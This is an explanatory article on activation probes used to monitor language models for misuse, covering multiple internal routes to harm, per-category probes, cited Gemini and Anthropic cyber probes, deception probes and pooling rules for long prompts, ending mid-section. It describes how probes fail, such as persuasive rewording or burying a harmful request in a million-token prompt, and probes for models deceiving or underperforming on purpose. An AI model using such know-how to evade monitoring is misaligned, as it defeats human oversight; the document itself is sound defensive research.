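# Using several activation probes to detect different routes to harmful output

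## Why one probe may miss some routes to the same harmful output

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the internal numbers a language model computes while processing a text, and returns a score for how likely the text is to be harmful. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every determined user, so a developer may add a monitor that screens requests or responses and steps in when it detects misuse. Another language model could do this screening, but running one on every conversation takes a lot of computation. A probe needs far less, because it reuses numbers the monitored model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the monitors now running on its Gemini models.

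A probe learns from examples, and harmful requests vary widely. If a model processes two kinds of harmful request differently, a probe trained on one kind may miss the other. This is a reason to use several probes, but how strong a reason depends on how language models represent harm internally.

### Activations, linear probes and error rates

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers, usually several thousand long). It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to each vector, using an attention mechanism to bring in information from earlier tokens and a small neural network to transform the result. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Because attention carries information forward, the activation at the last token of a request can reflect the whole request.

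The simplest probe is linear. It has one weight for each number in the activation, and it computes

score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), then converts the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the probe flags the text if this value exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts w and b until the values come close to the labels on the training examples. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations. The probe measures how far an activation extends along w and ignores any difference perpendicular to it.

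Suppose activations had only two numbers, and a probe had w = (2, −1), b = −3 and a threshold of 0.5. A harmful request with activation (3, 1) scores 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, which the sigmoid converts to 0.88, so the probe flags the request. A harmless request with activation (1, 1) scores −2, which the sigmoid converts to 0.12, so the probe doesn't flag it.

A probe's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Recall is one minus the false-negative rate. If a probe flags 100 of 10,000 harmless requests and 80 of 100 harmful ones, its false-positive rate is 1 percent and its false-negative rate is 20 percent. More than half of its 180 flags are still false alarms, because harmless requests are so much more common. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also raises more false alarms, so judging a probe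 requires both rates.

### One output, several internal states

Now suppose the model can also reach the same kind of harmful output from a second internal state, with activation (1, 3). The probe above gives this state a score of 2 − 3 − 3 = −4, or 0.02 after the sigmoid, which is lower than the score for the ordinary harmless request. The training worked, since the probe detects the first state well, but the second state lies in a direction the probe never learned.

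This situation is generally called multiple realizability. Hilary Putnam in 1967 and Jerry Fodor in 1974 argued that one mental state, such as pain, can have many physical bases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces the debate. Terence Horgan suggested in 1993 that a mental state might have different physical bases even within one person at a single moment, which is the version closest to a single language model.

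If 60 percent of harmful outputs arise from the first state and 40 percent from the second, a probe that catches 95 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second has an overall recall of 61 percent. A developer who tests the probe only on examples of the first state will measure a recall of 95 percent.

A neural network can have several mechanisms for one behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that more than one circuit (a subset of a network's components) could replicate the same behaviour of the same network. Its experiments examined whether explanations of a network are unique, so they don't show whether a model switches mechanisms when the wording of a harmful request changes.

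### Four senses of "route"

A route is one way of arriving at a harmful output, and researchers may distinguish routes in at least four ways. The first two are type of misuse, such as malware or fraud, and attack style, such as asking a plain question or putting the request inside a story. The third is context structure, which is whether the harmful material arrives in one short message, builds up over a conversation or sits inside a very long document. The fourth is internal computation, which is what happens inside the model between request and output. A developer can identify the first three from the text, but the fourth requires looking at activations.

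A probe labelled in one of these senses may not track the others. The harmful data of Kramár and colleagues all belong to one type of misuse, cyberattacks, but differ in context structure and attack style. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 13.69 percent of short attacks and 99.13 percent of attacks inside very long prompts, a structure absent from its training data. It also did badly on several unfamiliar attack styles. Its false-positive rate varied from 1.05 percent on ordinary short requests to 11.41 percent on short hard negatives, which are harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a famous data breach worked. Someone who knew only that the probe was labelled "cyber misuse" would know little about which attacks it could detect.

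Averaging a few high scores with hundreds of thousands of low ones hides the high ones, so the failure on long prompts doesn't show that the model represents harm differently there. In the same study, a linear probe trained in the same way but scored by the peak of a running average missed only 1.73 percent of the long attacks, though it also flagged 13.55 percent of harmless long prompts. Much of the signal was evidently still present along a direction learned from short texts, so the long attacks shared at least part of their internal computation with short harmful texts, despite their different context structure.

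When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the text partly shows its route to the answer. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels such reasoning sentence by sentence for four models. In 70 percent of the cases where the reasoning turned to carrying out something harmful, there was no warning or enabling step nearby. Routes through an earlier enabling step made up about 25 percent of cases in one model and 16 percent in another. Written reasoning is only a proxy for internal computation, but this difference suggests that the mix of routes depends on the model as well as the requests.

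### Evidence for more than one direction

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the directions for harmfulness and refusal in a model's activations. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and again a few tokens later, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. They computed a harmfulness direction at the earlier position by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. They computed a refusal direction at the later position in the same way, using accepted and refused instructions.

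On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. To check that the directions played different roles, the team asked the models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A probe trained on requests sorted by whether the model refused or answered them may therefore learn to detect refusal. It would then miss the harmful requests that the model answers, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

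The harmfulness direction also varied by type of misuse. Zhao and colleagues extracted one for each of the 11 categories in CatQA, a set of harmful questions. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with the others. Reversing the hate category's own harmfulness direction made the model stop classifying hateful instructions as harmful in 100 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for the average direction of all categories and 32 percent for the political campaigning direction. However, reversing the adult content direction worked as well as reversing the hate category's own, so the model does not always separate types of misuse the way people do.

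The same team also studied jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse, and found that the signals varied with the type of attack. With optimised strings of characters and role-play templates, the refusal signal dropped while the harmfulness signal in some cases stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes moved the harmfulness signal itself to the harmless side. A detector built on the harmfulness signal caught 91 to 100 percent of the character-string attacks but only 42 to 75 percent of the persuasive ones.

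A similarity of 0.6 could mean that each category's direction is a common harm direction plus information about topic, in which case a probe would lose nothing by ignoring the rest. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, tested this on three models. They computed a general harm vector g from a mixture of all 11 CatQA categories and a vector v for each category, and then removed from v the part that lies along g:

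residual = v − (v·ĝ)ĝ

Here ĝ is g scaled to length 1, so the residual is perpendicular to the general harm direction. The researchers added each residual to the activations of harmless instructions and asked the models whether the instructions could cause harm. If the residuals encoded only topic, the answers should not have changed. For hate, harassment and violence, the answers changed often, by 60.6 percentage points in Qwen2.5, and adult content also had a large effect in all three models. Several other residuals did almost nothing. The ranking of categories by effect was nearly the same in each model, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97. A probe confined to the general direction would therefore discard useful information about harm in some categories but very little in others.

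Research on refusal also suggests that one probe may miss some routes, though it bears on harm probes only indirectly. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that govern refusal, contrary to an earlier view that a single direction does. They also found cones, which are regions formed by adding basis directions in any positive proportion, and every direction in these cones governs refusal. They showed that perpendicular directions can still influence one another through later layers, and identified refusal directions that stay independent under a stricter test. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found one dominant direction in Llama 3 8B and smaller ones that correspond to hypothetical narrative and role-play, two familiar attack styles. *There Is More to Refusal in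 Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds directions that are distinct but draw on a shared core of features.

Directions also change with depth. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) traces a self-harm direction through four models. Neighbouring layers had similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.76 to 0.92, but the similarity between the first and last thirds of a network was only 0.14 to 0.38. The depth at which a harm signal appears also varies. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the signal appeared on average at layer 7.4 for jailbreaks, 14.2 for direct harmful requests and 19.4 for social stereotypes. A single direction also worked worst for social stereotypes. A probe at one early layer could miss a harm whose signal appears only in later layers.

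Many of these measurements may reflect the last token of the instruction rather than harm. Zhao's and Park's teams both read their harm directions at that token. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) checked harm directions read at the same position in 71 training runs and found that the identity of the final token alone could explain the readings. Park's team matched its harmful and harmless prompts closely in topic and form, which should reduce this problem, but many of the published pairs still end in different words. The changes in the models' judgements are better evidence than the cosine similarities, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that encoded only the final token would make a harmless instruction seem dangerous.

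### When a single probe is enough

Several routes may still pass through one shared representation, in which case one well-trained probe would detect them all. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B, one for each of 55 narrow kinds of harm. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the variance in the 55 weight vectors.

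In the same study, though, newly trained probes still classified accurately after the team removed each original probe's direction from the activations, so the first direction did not contain all the relevant information. The study used only 10 prompts for each kind of harm, and accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out prompts of the same sort to 0.65 on other datasets. The harmless examples for all 55 probes came from one general-purpose collection of instructions, so part of the common direction may reflect the difference between the harmful and harmless datasets.

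Even where directions differ, one probe may cover them. If 11 directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with one another, each has a similarity of √((1 + 10 × 0.6)/11), or about 0.8, with their average. A probe pointed along the average would register most of the shift that each category produces. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, found that the regions of activation space that encode harm differ between English and other languages, but linear probes could still detect harm in languages where the models often failed to refuse.

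The two-number example shows where this stops working. Probe A is the earlier probe, with w = (2, −1). Probe B swaps its weights, so w = (−1, 2), and a joint probe trained on both routes has w = (1, 1). All three have b = −3 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Request | Activation | Probe A | Probe B | Joint probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first route | (3, 1) | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Harmful, second route | (1, 3) | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
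| Ordinary harmless | (1, 1) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Hard negative | (2, 2) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The joint probe catches both harmful requests and passes the ordinary one, so two separate directions do not by themselves call for two probes. The hard negative is what defeats it. Its activation lies exactly halfway between the harmful ones, and a linear score at a midpoint is always the average of the scores at the two ends. Any single linear probe that flags both ends must flag the middle. Probes A and B, with a rule that flags a request if either does, get all four cases right. The argument for several linear probes is thus strongest in fields such as cybersecurity, where legitimate requests sit close to harmful ones. (A single non-linear probe could also draw the required boundary, given examples of both routes.)

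The probe's layer also matters. When Park and colleagues added a category residual at one layer, the activations at later layers usually moved towards the general harm direction, even though the residual was perpendicular to that direction at the layer where it was added. Signals that are separate in early layers may therefore converge in later ones, where a single probe could detect them together. The researchers inserted these signals artificially, so it remains to be shown that signals from natural requests converge in the same way.

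Models may differ in how much their representations of different kinds of harm overlap. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that compares an instruction's activations with the average activations of harmful and harmless examples. They tested it on texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset, which contained kinds of harm outside those examples. The Qwen2 version caught between 20 and 51 percent of the harmful texts, depending on the category, and adding around 50 examples of the relevant kind raised this to between 83 and 95 percent. The Llama 2 version caught 80 to 94 percent without added examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's harm directions are more alike across categories. Another possible explanation is that the Llama 2 version is more inclined to call any text harmful, since on a separate dataset of user conversations it recognised only 35.3 percent of harmless texts as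 harmless, against 80.1 percent for Qwen2. Separating the two explanations would take a comparison at equal false-positive rates.

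## Dividing misuse into routes and training a probe for each

A developer training several probes has to decide what each one should detect before collecting training data, because that choice determines how people label the examples. People can label examples by type of misuse, attack style or context structure, but not by the model's internal computation. The developer can therefore only check afterwards whether the classes correspond to different signals in the activations.

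### Choosing the classes

It makes sense to divide misuse by type when different types call for different responses. A company might block requests for ransomware but only log requests to scan a network for weaknesses, so it needs a separate score for each. Attack style seldom changes the response, since working ransomware does the same damage whether the user asked for it plainly or as part of a story. It is therefore usually better to include many attack styles in the training data for each type of misuse than to train a probe for each style.

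Research on detecting deception by language models gives this some support. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples learned shortcuts that failed after trivial changes to the text. Adding versions of the examples in four other styles produced probes that also worked on styles absent from the training data. The study's results for separate domains nevertheless favour several probes over a single direction. Each subject can still have its own probe, trained on examples in several styles.

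### Labelling positives and negatives

Each class needs harmful examples, ordinary harmless ones and hard negatives. Without hard negatives, a probe can do well in training by detecting the topic. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published lists of what its safety classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, should block and allow. It wants them to block tampering with system logs but allow log analysis, and to block writing or debugging malware but allow reverse engineering, which means taking malware apart to see how it works. The vocabulary in each pair overlaps heavily, so the harmless activity makes a good hard negative for the harmful one.

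The developer also has to decide whether to train a malware probe with other kinds of harmful requests, such as one for help with a romance scam, as negatives. Including the scam request as a negative makes the probe rely less on whatever the two kinds of harm share and more on what is specific to malware. If the developer leaves it out, the malware probe may rely on the shared signal and largely duplicate the scam probe, though it may also catch some kinds of misuse that nobody thought to include. A request that belongs to more than one class, such as one for a scam message with malware attached, should be a positive for both probes, because labelling it as a negative for either would train that probe to miss real cases.

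### One pooled probe or several specialised ones

Suppose the harmful training examples consist of 4,900 requests for malware and 100 requests for help with stealing data from a network. Training a single probe on all of them minimises the average loss, a penalty for wrong or uncertain scores. For the harmful examples this is

L = 0.98 × L(malware) + 0.02 × L(data theft)

where each term on the right contains the average loss for one class. Raising recall on malware from 95 to 96 percent corrects 49 examples, while raising recall on data theft from 10 to 50 percent corrects only 40. When the two improvements conflict, training will tend to favour malware. The developer can count each data-theft example 49 times to give the classes equal weight, but then a single mislabelled data-theft example also counts 49 times.

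A separate data-theft probe has a narrower target but only 100 positive examples to learn from. An activation usually contains several thousand numbers, and a linear probe with more weights than training examples can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even random ones. Perfect training accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the probe has learned to detect data theft. Developers reduce this problem with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Pooled training also reduces it, because the malware examples help to locate any direction that the two classes share. Zhao and colleagues' Qwen2 detector, for example, improved sharply with only about 50 examples of a kind of harm missing from its training data.

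Separate probes have separate thresholds, so the developer can tolerate more false alarms for ransomware than for network scanning. However, setting each threshold requires its own harmless data. If a probe raises no false alarms in 500 harmless conversations, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent (at 95 percent confidence), which may mean thousands of false alarms a day on a busy service. Using several probes also increases the total number of false alarms.

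A network with one output for each class is a compromise. Its early layers learn from all the examples, while each output has its own threshold. This only helps if the classes share some layers, because a linear probe with ten outputs, trained on the sum of ten losses, is equivalent to ten separate probes.

Separate probes suit classes that need different responses and each have enough training examples. If a rare class needs the same response as a common one, it may be better to train one probe on both and give the rare class's examples extra weight, unless hard negatives lie between the two classes, as in the earlier two-number example.

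### Anthropic's cyber probes

Anthropic's models have the best-documented sequence of deployed cyber probes. With Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic introduced six new cybersecurity probes to track different forms of potential misuse, although its launch announcement did not list the forms. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, writing for the company on the day of the release, explained that the probes measure activations while the model generates a response and help staff identify and respond to misuse. They said the company might later block malicious traffic in real time, which they expected to hinder legitimate research and some defensive work.

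The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners in April 2026, divided cyber misuse into three categories. Anthropic defined them by how often it expected harmless use:

- Prohibited use, such as developing computer worms, where harmless use should be very rare.
- High-risk dual use, such as exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw), where some use is harmless but offensive use could do significant harm.
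- Dual use, such as detecting vulnerabilities, where harmless use is frequent.

Probes monitored all three categories but did not trigger blocking, because the partners were trusted defenders who needed these capabilities. For future models on general release, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, high-risk dual use.

Claude Fable 5 was the general release of an even stronger model, and its probe became part of a blocking system. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic modelled this design on its earlier Constitutional Classifiers. To train the system, the company collected harmful cyber exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that most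 concerned it, and then repeatedly added attacks generated by automated adversaries. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, since it considered these the main means of widespread abuse. The training data therefore combined many attack styles within one broad subject.

Anthropic later published a more detailed division for Fable 5, with four categories and an intended response to each.

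| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, log tampering | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Exploit development, penetration testing, moving between machines on a network | Block until the company can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
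| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, reverse engineering malware | Allow |

When a request is blocked in the Claude apps, Anthropic sends it to its most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time of release, and tells the user. Software that calls the model directly receives a refusal with a stated category by default, but developers can opt in to the same fallback. The fallback makes false positives less harmful, because a legitimate user may still get help from a weaker model. It also lets Anthropic set a stricter threshold than it could with refusals alone.

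Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than earlier models, meaning that its safeguards block a wider range of harmless and low-risk requests out of caution. It acknowledged that this causes more false positives. It had also put robustness and coverage ahead of precision in order to launch sooner. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anthropic found that the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. The complete system therefore had high recall on one type of high-risk work. The test can't measure false positives, because every attempt was a genuine exploit-building task, and it doesn't separate the probe's contribution from that of the language model behind it.

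The number of probes behind these categories is uncertain. Anthropic wrote of "probes" for Opus 4.6, "probe classifiers" for Mythos Preview and a single "probe" followed by a language-model classifier for Fable 5. It mentioned only "classifiers" when describing the four Fable 5 categories. The six probes from February don't match the three categories from April or the later four. One probe might have several outputs, several probes might share a category, or the language model might make the finer distinctions on its own. The four categories are therefore evidence of how Anthropic divides misuse, but they don't establish that it trains a probe for each.

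These categories also divide misuse by purpose and risk, and there is little reason to expect each to match one internal computation. Prohibited use covers ransomware, hijacking internet routes and sabotaging power systems, which have little in common technically, so a probe for prohibited use would be a pooled probe. Similar work also falls into different categories. Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models could not easily find it and as low-risk if they could. The model's activations may reflect how hard the problem is, but they can't directly reveal what other models can do. The company says that legitimate penetration testing differs from the harmful kind in who does the work and with what authorisation. A probe can use this information only if the conversation indicates it.

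The category boundaries also change between models. Mythos Preview's dual-use category included all vulnerability detection, while the Fable 5 scheme split it by difficulty. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept the safeguards aimed at the same potentially risky exchanges but decided to allow some vulnerability discovery. After such a change, a developer who labeled each training example only as "high-risk" would have to relabel the data, but one who recorded the specific activity can regroup the existing examples. A developer who already has a separate probe for vulnerability finding may only have to change the response to its flags.

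### Targeted probes for deception

Researchers have measured the benefits of specialised probes in more detail for deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They worked mainly with Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

The researchers trained every probe on the same set of about 200 short factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. They inserted each statement as the model's response under two system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), one instructing the model to be honest and the other to engage in a particular type of deception. Only this pair of prompts changed from probe to probe. They trained the probe to identify from the activations which prompt the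 model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not simply detect whether the statement was true.

This method pairs every positive with a negative that has identical wording, which removes many differences in topic and style that a probe might exploit. It also means that the label records only the model's instructions, not what the model then did. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found a similar limit in its own probes, which detected that a model was under deceptive instructions but could not tell successful deception from failed attempts.

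Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and rules for selecting tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer, 2.5 percent for the set of facts and 0.6 percent for the token rule. When they repeated the experiment on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the prompt pair explained 71 percent. For probes of this kind, the definition of the target therefore affects performance far more than the facts used to illustrate it.

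The team then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own responses. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive response a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table compares a generic probe, trained with prompts that simply asked for honesty or deception, with the best of the 16 targeted probes on each dataset.

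| Type of deception tested | Generic probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on explicit instruction | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Producing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Targeting helped most where the generic probe failed, and made almost no difference where it already worked. In one case, the model was told to play a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked about known software faults. The model answered truthfully, but the generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The probe for overt lies correctly did not flag it. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may respond when the model departs from its assigned role, as it would here by telling the truth.

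The average gain of 0.108 overstates what a developer could expect, because the researchers chose the best targeted probe for each dataset after seeing the results. When they instead used a small validation sample to choose one probe for all ten datasets, the average rose only from 0.689 to 0.721. The largest single gain, from an AUC of 0.374 to 0.697, also overstates how much more information the targeted probe's scores carried. An AUC of 0.374 is worse than chance, so the generic probe's scores carried information but with the wrong sign. Reversing them would give 0.626, much closer to the targeted probe's result, though a developer without labelled examples would not know to reverse them.

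Two further tests examined whether a developer could choose the right probe in advance. In the first, the team generated new examples of each of the 16 deception types. The matching probe beat the generic one for 12 types and ranked in the top three for 8, compared with about 3 expected by chance. In the second, the team split each original dataset in half and chose the best probe on one half. That probe was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent expected by chance. A developer who has some examples of the target behaviour can therefore use them to choose a probe, but the name of a deception type is a much weaker guide.

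The 16 probes also overlapped heavily. Natarajan and colleagues found that scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. The deception probes formed four groups, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeiting. The 16 human-defined categories thus corresponded to perhaps four distinguishable signals, and a developer would probably lose little by dropping most of the probes.

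The study doesn't show whether pooled or specialised training works better, since none of its probes was trained on examples of all 16 types together. The researchers also trained a separate probe on most of each test dataset and evaluated it on the rest. These probes reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses within each dataset, even where every instruction-based probe did poorly. Some of that accuracy may come from incidental features of the datasets, but it suggests that real examples of the target behaviour are more useful for training than a carefully worded description of it.

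### Building misuse classes from smaller elements

A developer can also divide misuse into smaller elements that recur in several kinds of harm. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, defined 23 such elements, including creating content, building trust, making threats, discussing taxation and telling a user to click on something. Explicit rules then combine them into types of misuse. The rule for phishing, for example, is

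create content AND (tell the user to click OR tell the user to provide something OR personal information)

Someone who asks how phishing works should not trigger this rule unless the model also begins to write a message. The rule for racist content requires content creation, discussion of ethnic identity, and either threats or hate speech. A discussion of ethnic culture meets only some of these conditions, so the rule does not flag it.

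For each element, Rozenfeld and colleagues used 300 short texts written by GPT-4.1. They asked the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded the outputs of its attention mechanism at several layers. They then trained a small recurrent network on these recordings, with one output for each of the 23 elements. GAVEL is therefore a single detector with separate outputs and thresholds rather than a set of separate probes. Each training example had a positive label for one element and negative labels for the other 22, and the training data included no dedicated set of harmless conversations. The network could still recognise combinations, and 54 percent of the harmful conversations it detected contained tokens with more than one active element. An element counts as present if it appears at any token in a chosen window, which in these experiments was the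 whole conversation.

The team tested GAVEL on nine types of misuse, including phishing, racist content, election propaganda and three kinds of scam. Each type had 500 hard negatives and 150 harmful conversations, 50 of which were used to set the thresholds. The most relevant baseline was a classifier that used activations to detect the nine types directly. On Mistral 7B, an open model, this classifier had an average false-positive rate of 7 percent on the hard negatives, while GAVEL's rounded to zero.

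The published figures also allow a comparison of recall. They include balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless cases passed, so

recall = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 + false-positive rate

Average recall was about 91 percent for the direct classifier and 92 percent for GAVEL. On phishing, the direct classifier caught about 99 percent of harmful conversations but flagged 35 percent of the hard negatives. GAVEL caught about 94 percent and flagged almost none. On SQL injection, an attack on databases, the direct classifier had a recall of about 97 percent and a false-positive rate of 3 percent, while GAVEL's recall was about 88 percent. Requiring several elements at once removes false alarms, but the detector misses a harmful conversation if it fails to detect any one of the required elements.

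Some of GAVEL's advantage may come from where the team set the thresholds. Average AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, was 0.99 for GAVEL and 0.97 for the direct classifier. The gap was wider for phishing (0.99 against 0.89), so the elements and rules probably did improve the separation itself in that category.

GAVEL did worse on ordinary conversations than on the hard negatives. It flagged 8.8 percent of conversations from UltraChat, a general collection of dialogues with an AI assistant, and 0.8 percent from a collection of everyday dialogues. The hard negatives, like the harmful conversations and the training texts, came from GPT-4.1 and may cover a narrower range of situations than real use. The rules may also be broader than the developer intended. The rule for election propaganda requires only creating content and discussing electoral politics, so it would also match a school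 essay about an election.

The main practical advantage is that developers can reuse elements when a policy changes, editing a rule without retraining the detector if the necessary elements already exist. Rozenfeld and colleagues tried this with a form of deceptive marketing in which a model promotes its own services within medical advice. A rule that required both trust-building and healthcare as a topic caught 73 percent of cases, while GPT-4 caught 24 percent by reading the text. The team had to add an element for healthcare, which was not among the original 23, but could reuse the one for trust-building.

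## Choosing a probe design that works on long contexts

A probe usually scores every token, but a monitor requires one score for the whole text, so a pooling rule turns the token scores into one. As the two linear probes in the Gemini study showed, probes with the same training can catch very different attacks if their pooling rules differ, and the difference tends to grow with the length of the text. Gemini models accept prompts of about a million tokens, so an attacker can surround a short harmful request with a huge amount of harmless text.

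### How averages and maximums fail

Suppose a prompt has a million tokens. Twenty of them belong to a harmful request and score +5, and the rest are ordinary code and score −1. The mean score is

(20 × 5 − 999,980 × 1) / 1,000,000 = −0.9999

which is almost exactly what the code would score on its own. With a threshold of zero, mean pooling would flag the request only in a text shorter than 120 tokens. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the request moves the mean by about 0.0001 and harmless texts differ from one another by far more than that. The maximum score is +5 at any length.

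Taking the maximum causes the opposite problem. Divide a harmless prompt into a million short windows, and suppose each has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold by accident. If the windows are independent, the chance that at least one crosses it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

so the probe would flag about 63 percent of harmless prompts of this length. It would flag only 0.1 percent of harmless texts with a thousand windows, so a test on short texts would give no warning. Getting the rate on long prompts down to 1 percent would require an accident rate of about one in 100 million per window.

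The figure of 63 percent is too high for a probe with that false alarm rate, because real windows aren't independent. Neighbouring windows overlap, and a codebase that triggers one false alarm will often trigger several, which concentrates the alarms in fewer prompts. But adding harmless text to a prompt can never lower its maximum score, so the chance of a false alarm can't fall as the prompt gets longer.

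### Five pooling rules

In the formulas below, n is the number of tokens, s(t) is a linear probe's score at token t, and Σ is a sum over tokens. Mean pooling is

mean score = (1/n) × Σ s(t)

so every token has a weight of 1/n.

An exponential moving average keeps a running score and updates it at each token:

m(t) = α × s(t) + (1 − α) × m(t − 1), with m(0) = 0

The final score is the highest value of m. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the latest four tokens supply 94 percent of the running score. In the million-token example, m rises from −1 to 4.6 within the first four tokens of the harmful request, however much code surrounds it. The drawback is that one stray token at +5 would lift m to 2.

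An attention probe learns which tokens should count most. In the version that Kramár's team used, a small neural network first converts each activation into a shorter vector y(t). Two learned vectors, q and v, then give each token a weight and a value:

attention score = Σ [exp(q·y(t)) × (v·y(t))] / Σ exp(q·y(t))

A probe can have several pairs of q and v, called heads, and it adds up their scores.

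Learned weights reduce dilution without removing it. Suppose the harmful tokens in the example have values of +5 and the others −1, and that q·y(t) is 4 higher for the harmful ones. Each harmful token then has e^4, or about 55, times the weight of a harmless one. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the 20 harmful tokens would have 53 percent of the total weight, and the score would be about +2.2. In the million-token prompt, they would have 0.1 percent, and the score would be −0.99. That score would rise above zero only if the gap in q·y(t) were more than 9.2, and training on short texts does little to produce such a large gap.

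MultiMax, which Kramár's team introduced, drops the weights and takes the highest value for each head h:

MultiMax score = Σ over heads of the maximum over t of v(h)·y(t)

Each head can take its value from a different token. One might respond to the name of a piece of malware and another to a request to avoid detection, so a single probe can add up several kinds of evidence from distant parts of a prompt. In a long harmless codebase, though, the probe can also add up high values that ten heads take from ten unrelated tokens.

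The last design takes the maximum over short windows. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* had a simpler version, in which the final score is the highest plain average of the token scores in any window of fixed length. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists it among several designs for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Kramár's team replaced the plain average with an attention-weighted one over windows of ten tokens. For one head, the average for the window that ends at token t is

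r(t) = Σ [a(j) × v·y(j)] / Σ a(j), where a(j) = exp(q·y(j)) and j runs from t − 9 to t

and the final score is the highest r(t). Only ten tokens ever share the weight, so the length of the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage.

How well this rule resists stray tokens depends on the weights. If a window has one token at +5 and nine at −1, the plain average is −0.4, below a threshold of zero. But if the stray token's q·y is also 4 higher than the others', it gets 86 percent of the window's weight and the average rises to +4.2. The probe therefore has to learn to give such tokens a low weight or a low value.

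A monitor can compute all five scores in a single pass, without storing the activations of earlier tokens. For attention, Kramár and colleagues derive the update

A(new) = A(old) + β × (v·y − A(old))

where A is the average so far, y belongs to the newest token, and β is that token's share of all the weight up to that point. The rolling version only needs the weights and values of the last ten tokens and the highest average so far.

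### The Gemini tests

Kramár's team compared these designs for detecting cyber misuse in prompts of around a million tokens. The probes read activations from a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study covered only inputs, so the probes could score a complete prompt before the model began to answer.

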